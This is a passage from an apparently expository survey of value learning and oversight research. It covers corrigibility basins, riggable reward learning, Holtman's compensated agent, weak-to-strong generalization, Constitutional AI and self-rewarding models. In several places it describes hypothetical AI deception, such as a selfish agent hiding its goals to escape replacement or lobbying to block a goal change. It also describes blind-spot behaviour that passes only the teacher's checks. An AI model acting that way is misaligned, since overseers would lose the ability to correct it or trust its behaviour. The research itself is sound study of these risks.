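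Some of the evidence could come from decisions that people have judged in hindsight. Dearnaley weights decisions by importance as well as frequency. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system compares the two functions on 1,000 past decisions, and U′ agrees with people's considered judgement on 950 of them and U on 900. If U′ does better on 60 decisions about routine appointments and worse on ten about emergency surgery, the hospital should probably keep U, even though U′ agrees with people more often.

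A full comparison would be a large research project combining AI engineering with psychology and other human sciences. It would also be dangerous, because a powerful agent that adopted a worse function by mistake might do irreversible harm. Dearnaley therefore thinks the agent should comply if people try to shut it down in an emergency. It should also make sure that every new version still understands why it has to keep improving, since a version that didn't would stop improving. He accepts that the agent's deference may end once it has fully updated, so he relies on the research having gone well by then.

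Dearnaley doesn't expect every agent to be persuaded. He imagines a scale from caring only about the makers' interests to being as self-interested as an animal. An agent with a little self-interest would regard that self-interest as a construction fault and let people remove it, because the agent cares more about what they want. A very selfish agent might understand the whole argument and still refuse. The edge of the basin lies between these two, at the point where the motives balance. Language models could easily start outside the basin, since they learn from text written by self-interested people.

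One commenter doubted that an agent that was even partly selfish would give up its selfishness. If it wanted to survive unchanged and knew that people would replace it for being selfish, it would have a reason to hide what it wanted. Dearnaley agrees that deception would make the problem much harder. People couldn't rely on the agent's answers, so they would have to test whether it let them reduce its self-interest while it was still contained. An agent that recognised the test might mislead them into thinking they had reduced it.

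In his first post, Dearnaley concluded from GPT-4's answers to a few questions that the model was already inside the basin. For his second post, he tried out some individual steps of the argument and thought the model was close to the basin but perhaps not quite inside it. Both results are weak evidence, because a selfish agent could recite the argument just as well.

U* might also not be unique. Dearnaley answers that the agent needs a direction in which to improve more than an exact destination. If two villages are 2 km apart, a walker who starts 10 km south of the point halfway between them and walks 5 km north cuts the distance to each village from about 10 km to about 5 km. But at the halfway point, every step towards one village is a step away from the other. Similarly, if people's considered wishes could settle into two different patterns, an agent could make a lot of progress before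 anyone had to choose between them. At that point more research of the same kind might not help, and somebody would have to decide which pattern is better, or whether both are equally good.

### Knowing a purpose without sharing it

Readers of both posts objected that "purpose" can mean either the reason something exists or the goal it pursues. A clever agent would presumably discover why its makers built it, but, as Soares had pointed out, understanding what people meant doesn't make a system pursue it. The agent might conclude that its makers gave it the wrong goal and keep pursuing that goal anyway.

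Dearnaley concedes much of this. One of his requirements is that the agent already cares about what people want, and he expects that it will need to be approximately aligned from the start. So his argument shows at most that an agent that cares enough about its makers' wishes would try to serve them better. This would still matter, because the makers wouldn't have to specify their values in detail, but they would need some other way to make the agent care enough.

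Jeremy Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that even a cooperative agent and careful engineers can fix only the faults they find. He compares them to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake. They will soon fix the leaks and poor handling, but to prepare the ship to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Gillen thinks AI developers have no such theory for a system that has redesigned itself and thought hard about its own goals. Training can also stop bad behaviour from appearing in tests without removing its cause, so developers lose their evidence of the problem.

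Gillen grants that each fault the developers fix improves the odds a little, but he expects the improvement to level off quickly once the visible faults are gone. The AI could help look for hidden ones, but it would also be guessing, because it can't observe its future self either. Gillen thinks this path is nearly certain to fail. He bases that estimate on imagining designs that would pass every test and fail later, and he acknowledges that this exercise could exaggerate the risk. His objection is strongest for agents that change a great deal after testing. People would have more evidence for judging an agent that changed slowly and stayed close to what they had already checked.

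### An overseer with distorted values

Suppose that none of this goes wrong and the agent stays corrigible. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai asks what happens if the overseer is mistaken about her own values. The overseer might give too much weight to the ideology of her time, surround herself with advisers who agree with her, or fail to see the danger in some new experience that AI makes possible. A corrigible agent would faithfully help her act on these distorted preferences.

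Dai treats the overseer and the agent as a single system that may be wrong about what the overseer truly values, if it is possible to be wrong about this. To conclude that a corrigible AI is safe, we must then assume that this system will correct itself, so there must be a broad basin of attraction around human values as well as around corrigibility. But then an AI that tried to learn human values directly could also benefit from the basin around those values, and Christiano's argument would give people less reason to prefer a corrigible agent.

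A commenter replied that the basin is probably broad if people are careful in the right way. People are less likely to be wrong about general principles of learning and thinking than about particular values, and they can use good principles to find faults in those same principles. For example, an overseer who regularly listens to the best arguments against her views may discover that she has been overconfident, which can improve her reasoning about everything else. An AI that investigated values in roughly the way thoughtful people do might then remove mistakes faster than it introduced new ones.

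This is plausible for someone who already has such habits, but one of Dai's examples is an overseer who has no interest in hearing arguments against her moral beliefs. She might reject the process that would correct her. Dai answered that, at a generous estimate, about three people were working full-time on these questions in relation to AI, so humanity would need a lot of luck. Another commenter argued that corrigible AI at least avoids locking in a wrong guess about values. Dai thought the overseer's bad habits could lock in a wrong guess anyway. If a value-learning AI had learned those habits, people might be able to examine them and notice the problem.

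The commenters also discussed whether people might approve every step of a long process that leads to a terrible outcome. Over several generations, an AI would help shape the society people grow up in, and those people would then correct the AI. Each change might seem reasonable to people at the time, even if their great-grandparents would have been horrified by the result. This could happen without deception, but the danger is greater if the AI has something to gain from changing people's answers.

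### How a learner can profit from steering its lessons

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, showed how easily a value learner can acquire such an interest. In simplified notation, his agent chooses the action with the highest score on this formula:

score of an action = Σ over w of P(w | action) × [ Σ over u of P(u is right | w) × u(w) ]

Here w is a possible course of events, including whatever people tell the agent, and u is a possible utility function. The agent's actions affect what people tell it, and what they tell it determines how it will score the result.

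Armstrong's example, named after an Eddie Izzard sketch, is an agent that is equally unsure whether it should value cake or death. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and each cake or death is worth 1 if it is the right thing to value. It can also ask which one is right before it acts. If it has no idea what the answer will be, asking is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, because it can then choose the action that fits the answer. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to kill three people, which is worth only ½ × 3 = 1.5, so it asks.

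Suppose the agent has worked out that people will say "cake". Asking is then worth only 1, because the agent would bake one cake after hearing the answer. Killing three people without asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values remain evenly split until it hears the answer. It therefore avoids the question and kills three people. If baking had been the easier option, it would have been eager to ask, and might have schemed to get the answer it wanted.

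The household robot didn't have this problem, because its owner's wish existed before the robot asked and her answer only revealed it. In Armstrong's example, the answer itself changes which values count as right. He proposed a rule that would remove the incentive, which he called "conservation of expected ethics":

expected P(u is right) after any action = P(u is right) now

An agent that follows this rule can still learn. It can expect an answer to move its belief that it should value cake from 50% to either 0% or 100%, as long as it thinks both outcomes are equally likely. But if it already knows that the answer will be "cake", it must value cake now, and it gains nothing by not asking.

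The rule leaves a loophole. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be harder to produce, but expects people to tell it that the harder one is right. Hearing this answer doesn't change the overall odds of cake against death, so the rule allows it. But the agent would then have to produce one of something instead of three, so it would rather not hear the answer. Armstrong closed the loophole by requiring the rule to hold given any fact the agent might learn, but he didn't know how to build an agent that meets this requirement.

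Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, tested simple agents of this kind. Each agent played a child who would become either a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent said. It earned 10 reward points for collecting money if banker was the right career, or 1 for collecting a stethoscope if doctor was, and lost 0.1 for each step. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct. For comparison, they trained agents that used the answer the mother would give if asked, whether or not they asked her.

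| What the agent knows beforehand | What the ordinary agent does | Score it expects | Score by the mother's answer | Comparison agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing; the parents may disagree | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
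| The parents agree, but not on what | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent makes a pointless trip to hear something it already knows, because banking becomes its goal only when the mother says so. In the second, it knows that asking would make it a doctor, so it avoids the question. The researchers call a learning process riggable if the agent can push the expected result in a direction it prefers, as it can in both cases. They proved that the possible goals of any such process can be relabelled so that the agent would do something certain to be worse by every one of those goals.

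An agent can also interfere without changing the odds. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for its opponent's victory instead. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose victory is rewarded, but the agent now only has to lose, which is much easier. To rule this out, the researchers want learning to be uninfluenceable, meaning that the right goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control. The last row of the table meets this condition, because either parent reveals the same fact.

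### Removing the reason to steer

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to illustrate one remedy. If people tell an agent to pursue the goal that they will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write its own goal there. If they instead tell it to pursue the goal they would have written if they had never switched it on, it can still tamper with the envelope, but it won't learn anything from that about what they would have written.

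This protection makes later correction harder. The researchers say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so people would have to get a lot right in advance, including exactly what counts as asking a parent. A goal that people would have written without the agent also leaves out anything they might learn with its help, so the agent has to ignore their later views even if its help would have made them wiser about what they want.

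Another remedy lets people change the agent's goal and compensates the agent for the change. Suppose it expects to score 20 under its current goal and 8 under the new one. When people change the goal, it receives 20 − 8 = 12 extra points, so it expects 20 in total either way. Armstrong proved in 2015 that such an agent pursues its old goal fully before the change and its new goal fully afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking the change or bringing it about. But it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now, and it has no particular reason to preserve the equipment through which people change its goal.

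Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, turned this idea into a more detailed design. Authorised people upload a new reward function through a special terminal, and a permanent outer function adds the compensation. Holtman tested the design in a simulated car factory where the agent at first valued petrol cars at 2 and electric cars at 1. After the agent's sixth action, people changed the value of a petrol car to −2. The agent could delay this change by building nine petrol cars instead of ten and using what it saved to lobby. An agent without the compensation lobbied, and with enough influence it prevented the change, while the compensated agent never lobbied at any level of influence.

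In a second version, people would break the factory's petrol-car equipment if the agent ignored their instructions. Here the compensated agent lobbied when its influence was moderate. It calculates its compensation by imagining a future in which it keeps the old goal and people break the equipment some time after the change. Delaying the real change also delays the imagined attack, so the agent gets credit for more petrol cars before the equipment breaks. The incentive disappeared when the agent was more influential. Holtman found this encouraging but thought it unclear whether anyone could remove the incentive completely in real life.

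The compensated agent also plans as if its goal will never change, which Holtman calls "bureaucratic blindness". In one simulation, just before its goal changed, it stopped production to build more petrol-car equipment, which it then never used. Holtman compares it to a government agency that keeps processing grants under an old policy until the day the new one takes effect, even if its staff know the grants don't work. Planning this way keeps the people at the terminal in control, but it also gives the agent no reason to ask them whether they still want petrol cars. Armstrong suggested adding a preference for learning, which would bring back some incentive to steer, though designers could at least calculate how large that incentive would be.

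The agent also does not protect people from their own mistakes. In Holtman's example, if people changed their minds about global warming and uploaded the old reward function again, the agent would go back to building petrol cars.

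## Weak-to-strong training and chains of teachers and students

Unlike Holtman's factory agent, a learner that already knew a lot about what people want might treat their flawed judgements as evidence and form a more accurate view than theirs. Researchers study this possibility with weak-to-strong training, in which a more capable model (the student) learns from the labels of a less capable one (the teacher). The teacher stands in for fallible people, and the student for an AI system that surpasses them.

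Suppose a five-year-old sorts photographs of birds into "ducks" and "not ducks" and gets one in five wrong. An ornithologist who doesn't speak the child's language studies the two piles to work out what the child's word means. Ducks fit the piles better than any other group of birds she knows, so she settles on that meaning, and from then on she sorts better than the child. She already knew about ducks and used the piles only to identify which of many familiar groups the child had in mind.

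This works less well if the child puts every goose in the duck pile. The ornithologist may then decide that "duck" means "waterfowl" and misplace geese even more consistently than the child did.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument about language models. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. A weak teacher then only needs to show the model which judgement people want, rather than teach it to judge code.

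### How much of the gap a student recovers

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, first trained a small model on correct labels to serve as the teacher. The teacher then labelled new examples, and a larger model trained on those labels. For comparison, another copy of the larger model trained on correct labels. The researchers summarised each result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

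Suppose the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, its student 72%, and the comparison model 80%. The PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels gets 1.

The models were related to GPT-4, and pre-training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pre-training the smallest. The researchers tried three kinds of task. They also tested chains, in which a slightly larger model learned from the teacher, then labelled data for an even larger one, and so on through two intermediate sizes.

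| Task | Gap recovered in one step | Effect of intermediate sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Small gains |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Clear gains, especially for large students |
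| Predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | None |

Students nearly always did better than their teachers, but they gained least on reward modelling, the closest of the three tasks to learning values. Chains helped in chess because students recovered much of a small gap but little of a large one. On the other tasks, a wider gap didn't reduce the share they recovered, so there was less to gain from smaller steps.

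Students that trained for too long picked up their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was large, accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose at first and then fell before the student had gone through the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language questions. But finding that moment required checking the student against correct answers, which people wouldn't have when supervising a system that surpassed them.

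Adding a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's, worked better. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly worsened the results of smaller students, presumably because their own answers were less reliable.

The best remedy for reward modelling was to let the student first read the conversations without seeing which answers people had preferred. This raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, perhaps because it made the relevant concepts easier for the student to learn to use. None of the methods worked on every task. According to *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), weak supervision still typically recovers only part of the gap.

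### Learning which labels to trust

A student might recover more if someone first threw out the labels that were probably wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small neural network to do this. Their method has four steps:

1. The teacher answers questions for which the researchers have correct answers.
2. The filter, which they call a trust function, reads the teacher's internal activity at the end of each answer and learns to predict whether the answer is right.
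3. The teacher answers new questions, and the filter scores these answers without seeing the correct ones.
4. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

The filter uses the teacher's internal activity because language models are often confident when they are wrong. That activity can contain signs of a mistake that don't appear in the answer.

In one experiment, the filter learned from a large set of exam questions and then rated a teacher's answers to five other sets of multiple-choice questions. The teacher, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 52.6%. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 79.4% before training, 86.0% after training on unfiltered labels, 87.1% on filtered labels and 87.0% on correct labels. The filter added little because unfiltered labels already worked almost as well as correct ones. It helped more in another family of models, where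 unfiltered labels raised the largest student's score from 73.8% to only 74.7%, while filtered labels raised it to 80.9% and correct labels to 81.2%.

The researchers then used chess puzzles to test a chain in which each student became the teacher of a larger one. The untrained models often failed to produce a valid move, so the researchers first trained the smallest model briefly on 10,000 puzzles with correct answers. It could then solve 6.9% of test puzzles, and it served as the first teacher in the chain. The table shows how the largest student, with 14 billion parameters, performed after different kinds of training.

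| What the largest student learned from | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| The smallest teacher, unfiltered | 38.1% |
| A chain of teachers, unfiltered | 39.1% |
| Correct labels | 40.0% |
| The smallest teacher, filtered | 44.1% |
| The 8-billion-parameter teacher, filtered | 46.1% |
| A chain of teachers, filtered | 48.2% |

Chaining added one percentage point without the filter and about four with it. In the unfiltered chain, each student also trained on its predecessor's wrong moves. The filter removed most of those moves before the next student trained on them.

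This is one of the clearest examples of a learner that improves over several rounds of teaching, but the chain also depended on correct answers from outside it. A filter reads the activity of one particular teacher, so each new teacher needs a new filter, which needs correct answers to learn from. The researchers chose chess partly because a huge public collection of solved puzzles could supply these answers.

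### How a student can beat "correct" labels

The student taught by a teacher that solves 6.9% of puzzles learned more than the student taught from an answer key, partly because the two practised on different puzzles. Each had 50,000, but the filter favoured easier ones for the teacher's student, since the teacher was more likely to be right on those.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested whether the filter helped only because it selected easier puzzles. They trained other students on unfiltered labels for puzzles with the same mix of difficulty as the filtered set. The two smaller students did better than with an ordinary mix, but still worse than with the filter. The two larger students did slightly worse than with an ordinary mix.

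The answer key was also imperfect. It lists one best move for each puzzle, and the filter sometimes accepted a different move from the teacher. Stockfish, a very strong chess program, often rated the teacher's move higher. About two-thirds of these supposedly wrong moves led to a winning checkmate.

The researchers then kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with those in the answer key. This changed fewer than 5% of the labels, and the largest student's score fell only from 44.1% to 43.6%. So most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. The filtered puzzles also made the updates to the student's network more consistent in direction during training, which may have helped it learn more from the same number of examples.

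A student that outperforms one trained on "correct" labels in this way has mainly had better examples to learn from, and has discovered little that the correct labels lacked. This is still useful, because people who can't judge the hardest cases may be able to choose good easier ones. But it is weaker evidence that learners can surpass their teachers' knowledge than it would seem from the scores alone.

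### What the filter needs

The filter's accuracy improves with the number of correct answers it is trained on. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, a filter trained on 100 chess puzzles gives the right one a higher score about 76% of the time. With 1,000 puzzles this rises to 84%, and with 50,000 to 96%.

How well a filter works also depends on the format of the task. A filter trained on one set of multiple-choice questions ranked answers to other sets correctly 92% of the time. A filter trained on chess did so only 56% of the time on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Even within chess, the filter didn't always make up for a weak teacher. In the other family of models, the largest student solved 41.5% of puzzles when trained on filtered labels and 54.5% when trained on correct ones.

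To use such a filter for values, people would first need a set of value judgements they knew to be right. If they consistently mislabelled some of them, the filter would learn to accept the same mistakes. People would also want to train it on questions they find easy and apply it to ones they find hard, which may be a bigger change than moving from one exam to another. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend investigating whether filters select or suppress particular ideological viewpoints.

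### Gain from disagreement

If a student has done its best to fit the teacher's labels and still disagrees with some of them, the disagreement can be a good sign. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

where each quantity is an average squared difference.

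Suppose the student is learning how much residents mind noise at night, the true relationship is a straight line, and the student can learn only straight lines. The teacher's labels are 0.2 too high on average, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to its squared error. They also wobble in a way that no straight line can follow, which adds another 0.04. The student learns the line closest to the labels, which removes the wobble but keeps the 0.2 error. The disagreement between student and teacher is therefore 0.04, and the student's error is 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04.

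The constant error of 0.2 remains, and a straight line can reproduce it perfectly. If that were the teacher's only fault, the student would agree with the teacher everywhere and gain nothing. A shared human bias could have the same effect if it is simple enough for the student to fit.

The proof assumes that the student could learn the correct answer, that it could also learn an average of any two answers it could learn, and that it fits the teacher's labels as closely as it can. A student that ignored its teacher would disagree with it a great deal without being any better. In experiments on both artificial and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that students' gains closely matched their disagreement with the teacher. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result to tasks where a model sorts things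 into categories.

Other results limit how much a student can gain. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived upper and lower bounds on the student's error, and traced the main limits to the teacher's own error and to the goal of matching its labels. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied a simple two-layer network and found a more exact limit, which builds on earlier work by Medvedev and colleagues:

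student's error ≥ (teacher's error)²

Error is scaled so that a student that has learned nothing has an error of 1. If the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's can fall to 0.01 at best.

The student gets this close only if it stops training at the right time. In the simplest case, it learns the true pattern first and the teacher's mistakes later, because the mistakes are mostly spread over finer details. If it trains indefinitely, it ends up reproducing the teacher exactly. When the truth combines simple and complicated patterns, the right time to stop for one may be wrong for the other, and Oliveira and Paquette give examples in which the student falls short of the limit for this reason. Human values presumably combine both kinds of pattern, and nobody has a set of correct answers that would show when to stop.

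### Why the student has to know something first

The students in those simple networks started with no knowledge, so pre-training isn't always necessary. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed in a mathematical model that it is necessary for harder concepts, ones with no simple trend for an untrained student to follow. A student that starts from random settings learns essentially nothing in the time available, even from correct labels, so it can't beat a teacher that is at least somewhat informative.

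Pre-training can put the student in the right concept's basin of attraction, the region close enough to the concept for training to pull the student closer. But the teacher's systematic errors pull in another direction, so the student stops improving short of the concept, where the two pulls balance. More training on the same teacher's labels can't get it past that point.

The researchers tested this with 154 snapshots of one language model and 317 of another, saved at different stages of pre-training. They trained each snapshot on a smaller model's judgments of which answers were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest snapshots were no more accurate than their teachers. Later ones were more accurate, but the gains levelled off as pre-training continued. A snapshot's success was closely related to how easily a simple linear test could detect the relevant concept in its internal activity.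 This measure predicted success better than the snapshot's ability to predict text did.

Yao and colleagues modelled pre-training as finding the direction in which the data vary most. This leaves out much of what a language model learns, but their results support the idea that labels mainly point to concepts a student already has. If so, a value learner could surpass its supervisors only where pre-training had given it a better concept of what people want than the supervisors' labels expressed.

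### Passing on a change instead of an answer

A student that is already better than its teacher can get worse by copying it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 28.5% to 51.3% after reinforcement learning. A larger model that already scored 56.7% fell to about 50% when it learned to imitate the small one.

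The researchers therefore passed on only what training had changed in the small model. For each possible next word, they calculated

change = log P(word after training) − log P(word before training)

and encouraged the larger model to make the same change from its own starting point. Suppose training leads a small model to check its answers 30% of the time, up from 10%, and a larger model already does so 40% of the time. Imitation would pull the larger model down towards 30%. If it changed its odds of checking by the same factor as the small model, it would check 72% of the time. In the experiment, this method raised the larger model's score from 56.7% to 63.1%.

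Copying a teacher can also harm a student's skills outside the subject being taught. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student's score for following instructions fell from 26.3% to 25.9% after it imitated a small mathematics expert. A different weak-to-strong method raised the score to 27.0%. These differences are small, and both methods greatly improved the student's answers to difficult science questions.

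For value learning, people could train a small model they can supervise closely and pass the resulting change on to a larger one. But Feng and colleagues also showed that, in theory, the change contains the same information as the reward that produced it. If that reward favoured flattery, the larger model would learn to flatter too, and it would start out more capable. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* adds that a student trained to reproduce a teacher's change gains only the improvements the teacher made. The paper's method uses the teacher's change to adjust how strongly the student learns from its own experience.

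### Small models are not people

Burns and colleagues warned that their experiments might make the problem look easier than it is. Their large models hadn't been trained to predict what small models would say, and the largest copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller students did. In early tests with artificial mistakes, students also learned more of the truth when the mistakes were harder to imitate. Future AI systems will have read an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones. A student like that could easily become a human simulator, which gives the answer its judges would give.

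The large models' training data probably also included examples of people doing similar tasks well. Questions like those in a science test appear all over the internet, often with good answers. But no text contains examples of judgement better than any human's, so to exceed human judgement, a student would have to draw on knowledge that no one in its training data had applied.

One small experiment suggests that a student model can surpass its teacher even if its pre-training included no examples of the task. AlexNet, an old image classifier, labeled pictures to train a newer model that had been pre-trained only on unlabeled images. The newer model became much more accurate than AlexNet.

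A harder problem for value learning is that measuring PGR requires labels that are treated as correct. In the reward-modelling experiments, those labels were the choices of human raters. A student with a PGR of 1 would predict those choices as well as a model trained on them directly, including the choices the raters would regret if they knew more. If a student had understood the raters' wishes better than the raters did, its score would have gone down.

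In chess, Stockfish could show that some of the teacher's "wrong" moves were better than the official ones. No program can show who is right when a student disagrees with a town's residents about whether a tram line is worth losing their old market. The residents could think about it longer, perhaps with an assistant's help, and see whether they come to agree with the student. Similarly, Burns and colleagues regard weak-to-strong training and better human oversight as complementary, because the strong model can help improve its supervisor's labels.

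Researchers could also make the experiments more realistic. Burns and colleagues suggested having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise a strong model. For values, a student might learn from people's hasty judgements and then try to predict what the same people conclude after weeks of reflection. It would need to predict those conclusions better than the hasty judgements do to show that it had learned something about the people's wishes that they hadn't yet expressed. Researchers would still be treating the later judgement as correct.

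### Good behaviour where the teacher can check

A student may satisfy its teacher on every case the teacher understands and behave badly on the rest. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) gives the example of a teacher that recognises some dangerous drugs but doesn't know about amphetamine or methamphetamine. If the teacher raises no objection to amphetamine during training, the student might infer that the teacher won't recognise methamphetamine either. The student could then refuse to help with the drugs the teacher knows but help with methamphetamine, and it would look safe on a test that contained only drugs familiar to the teacher.

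To look for mistakes in such blind spots, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, trained models on preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They counted how many of a student's mistakes were confident ones on questions where the teacher was unsure. A mistake counted if the student's confidence in the better answer was below 25% and the teacher's was between 25% and 75%.

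They compared four combinations of training methods on two datasets. The highest share of blind-spot mistakes was 45.7%, when both teacher and student were trained with reinforcement learning. The same combination reached 7.3% on the other dataset. Students trained to imitate the answers their teachers preferred stayed at or below 4% in all four cases, while the reinforcement-learning students ranged from 1.9% to 45.7%. Reinforcement learning pushes a student further towards answers its reward model scores highly, which might explain the difference.

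This evidence is preliminary because it covers only eight cases, all with Llama models. The figures are shares of each student's mistakes, so a high figure doesn't necessarily mean that the student made many mistakes. Osooli and colleagues use the term "blind-spot deception" for cases where a student is confidently wrong and its teacher is unsure, but a student can make such mistakes without trying to deceive anyone. They found that these mistakes were more common when a student's confidence varied widely from answer to answer, and suggest using this variation as a warning sign.

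Blind spots matter most for the safe action set. If an AI system controls a chemical plant, the engineer who trained it couldn't correct its mistakes on settings that she couldn't have approved unaided. A perfect record on familiar settings is therefore weak evidence that the system is right about unfamiliar ones.

Earlier work on blind spots proposed a chain of intermediate models as a partial remedy, since each teacher would recognise more cases than the one before. A somewhat larger teacher might recognise methamphetamine and correct the student. But if that teacher had learned to behave well only where its own teacher could check, it might pass this behaviour on to the student.

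Filtering could make the problem harder to see. A trust function removes labels that are probably wrong, so the student learns from more accurate labels but gets few or none in the areas where its teacher is least reliable. In chess, students trained this way solved many puzzles that their teachers couldn't. A student that had never received a label about methamphetamine would have to work out the right behaviour from labels about other drugs, and the teacher couldn't check whether it had done so correctly.

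## Models that grade their own training data

In weak-to-strong training, the teacher and the student are different models. A model can also write its own training examples, grade them and learn from the grades. This appeals to developers because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and because the grader may improve along with the learner. But when one model is both teacher and student, the source of any new accuracy is less obvious.

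### Training on written principles

At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human judgements about harm with 16 written principles. They began with a model that people had trained only to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything. The first stage of their method had four steps:

1. The model answers a request that someone designed to provoke a harmful answer.
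2. It criticises its answer according to a principle picked at random.
3. It rewrites the answer, then repeats steps 2 and 3 with other principles.
4. A fresh model learns to give the rewritten answers straight away.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommends an app, criticises its own answer as an invasion of privacy, and then advises the user not to do it.

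In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each request, and another language model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. The researchers combined about 183,000 of these choices with about 135,000 human judgements of helpfulness and trained a reward model on both sets. They then trained the final model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

The principles had little detail. One was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Like the labels in weak-to-strong training, such a principle mostly points to an idea that the model has already learned from human writing.

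Human raters found the final model less harmful than an earlier one trained on human judgements of harm, and about as helpful. The earlier model often evaded sensitive questions, because the people who trained it had rewarded evasion. The new model almost never evaded them. In a sense, it went beyond human supervisors who had shared a mistake. But the comparison was a little unfair, since the raters in the final test had instructions to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, and the earlier raters hadn't. People with the newer instructions might have produced equally good training data. The written principles were easier to correct than a set of human judgements, though. When the model became too accusatory, the researchers reworded some of the principles instead of collecting thousands of new judgements, and this seemed to help.

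The model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, but its rewritten answers were generally less harmful. Large models did almost as well when they skipped the criticism and went straight to rewriting. This suggests that they had already learned what a harmless answer looks like and mainly needed a prompt asking for one.

Training for too long led to overoptimisation, in which the model added stock phrases such as "you are valued" to its answers to most hostile requests. If the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, it became nearly certain of almost every choice, and the model trained on those choices gave more extreme answers. The researchers got better results by restricting the overconfident judge's recorded probabilities to 40–60%.

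### A judge that improves with the learner

The judge in that experiment never changed. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) let the judge learn too, by using a single model to write answers and grade them. They started with Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer.

In each later round, the current model wrote four answers to each of several thousand new requests. It graded each answer three times, out of five, on qualities such as relevance and clarity, and averaged the scores. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each request and trained the model to favour the higher-scoring one. The resulting model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

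| | Human examples only | One round of its own data | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that GPT-4 preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answers | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Score on maths, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Accuracy on difficult science questions | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Length of answers (first model = 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

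The final model beat an early version of GPT-4 on the first of these tests. It also got better at grading, although its training data included no new examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues thought this was because grading is a form of instruction following, which the model was getting better at.

Most of the improvement in judging came from people, however. Before training on 1,630 grading examples that the researchers had checked against human rankings, the model agreed with people 65.1% of the time. The examples added 13.6 percentage points, and the two rounds of self-grading added three. The wording of the grading instructions mattered even more. Using a different five-point scale before any of this training lowered the model's agreement from 65.1% to 26.6%.

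The longer answers make the other gains harder to interpret, because AI judges tend to prefer length. Yuan and colleagues compared 50 sets of answers themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and also preferred the later models, so length may not explain all of the gains. The model improved little at maths and logic, and the researchers concluded that their method mainly helped it use what it already knew. They expected the improvement to level off in realistic settings. They ran no safety tests.

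### What a judge might know that a writer doesn't

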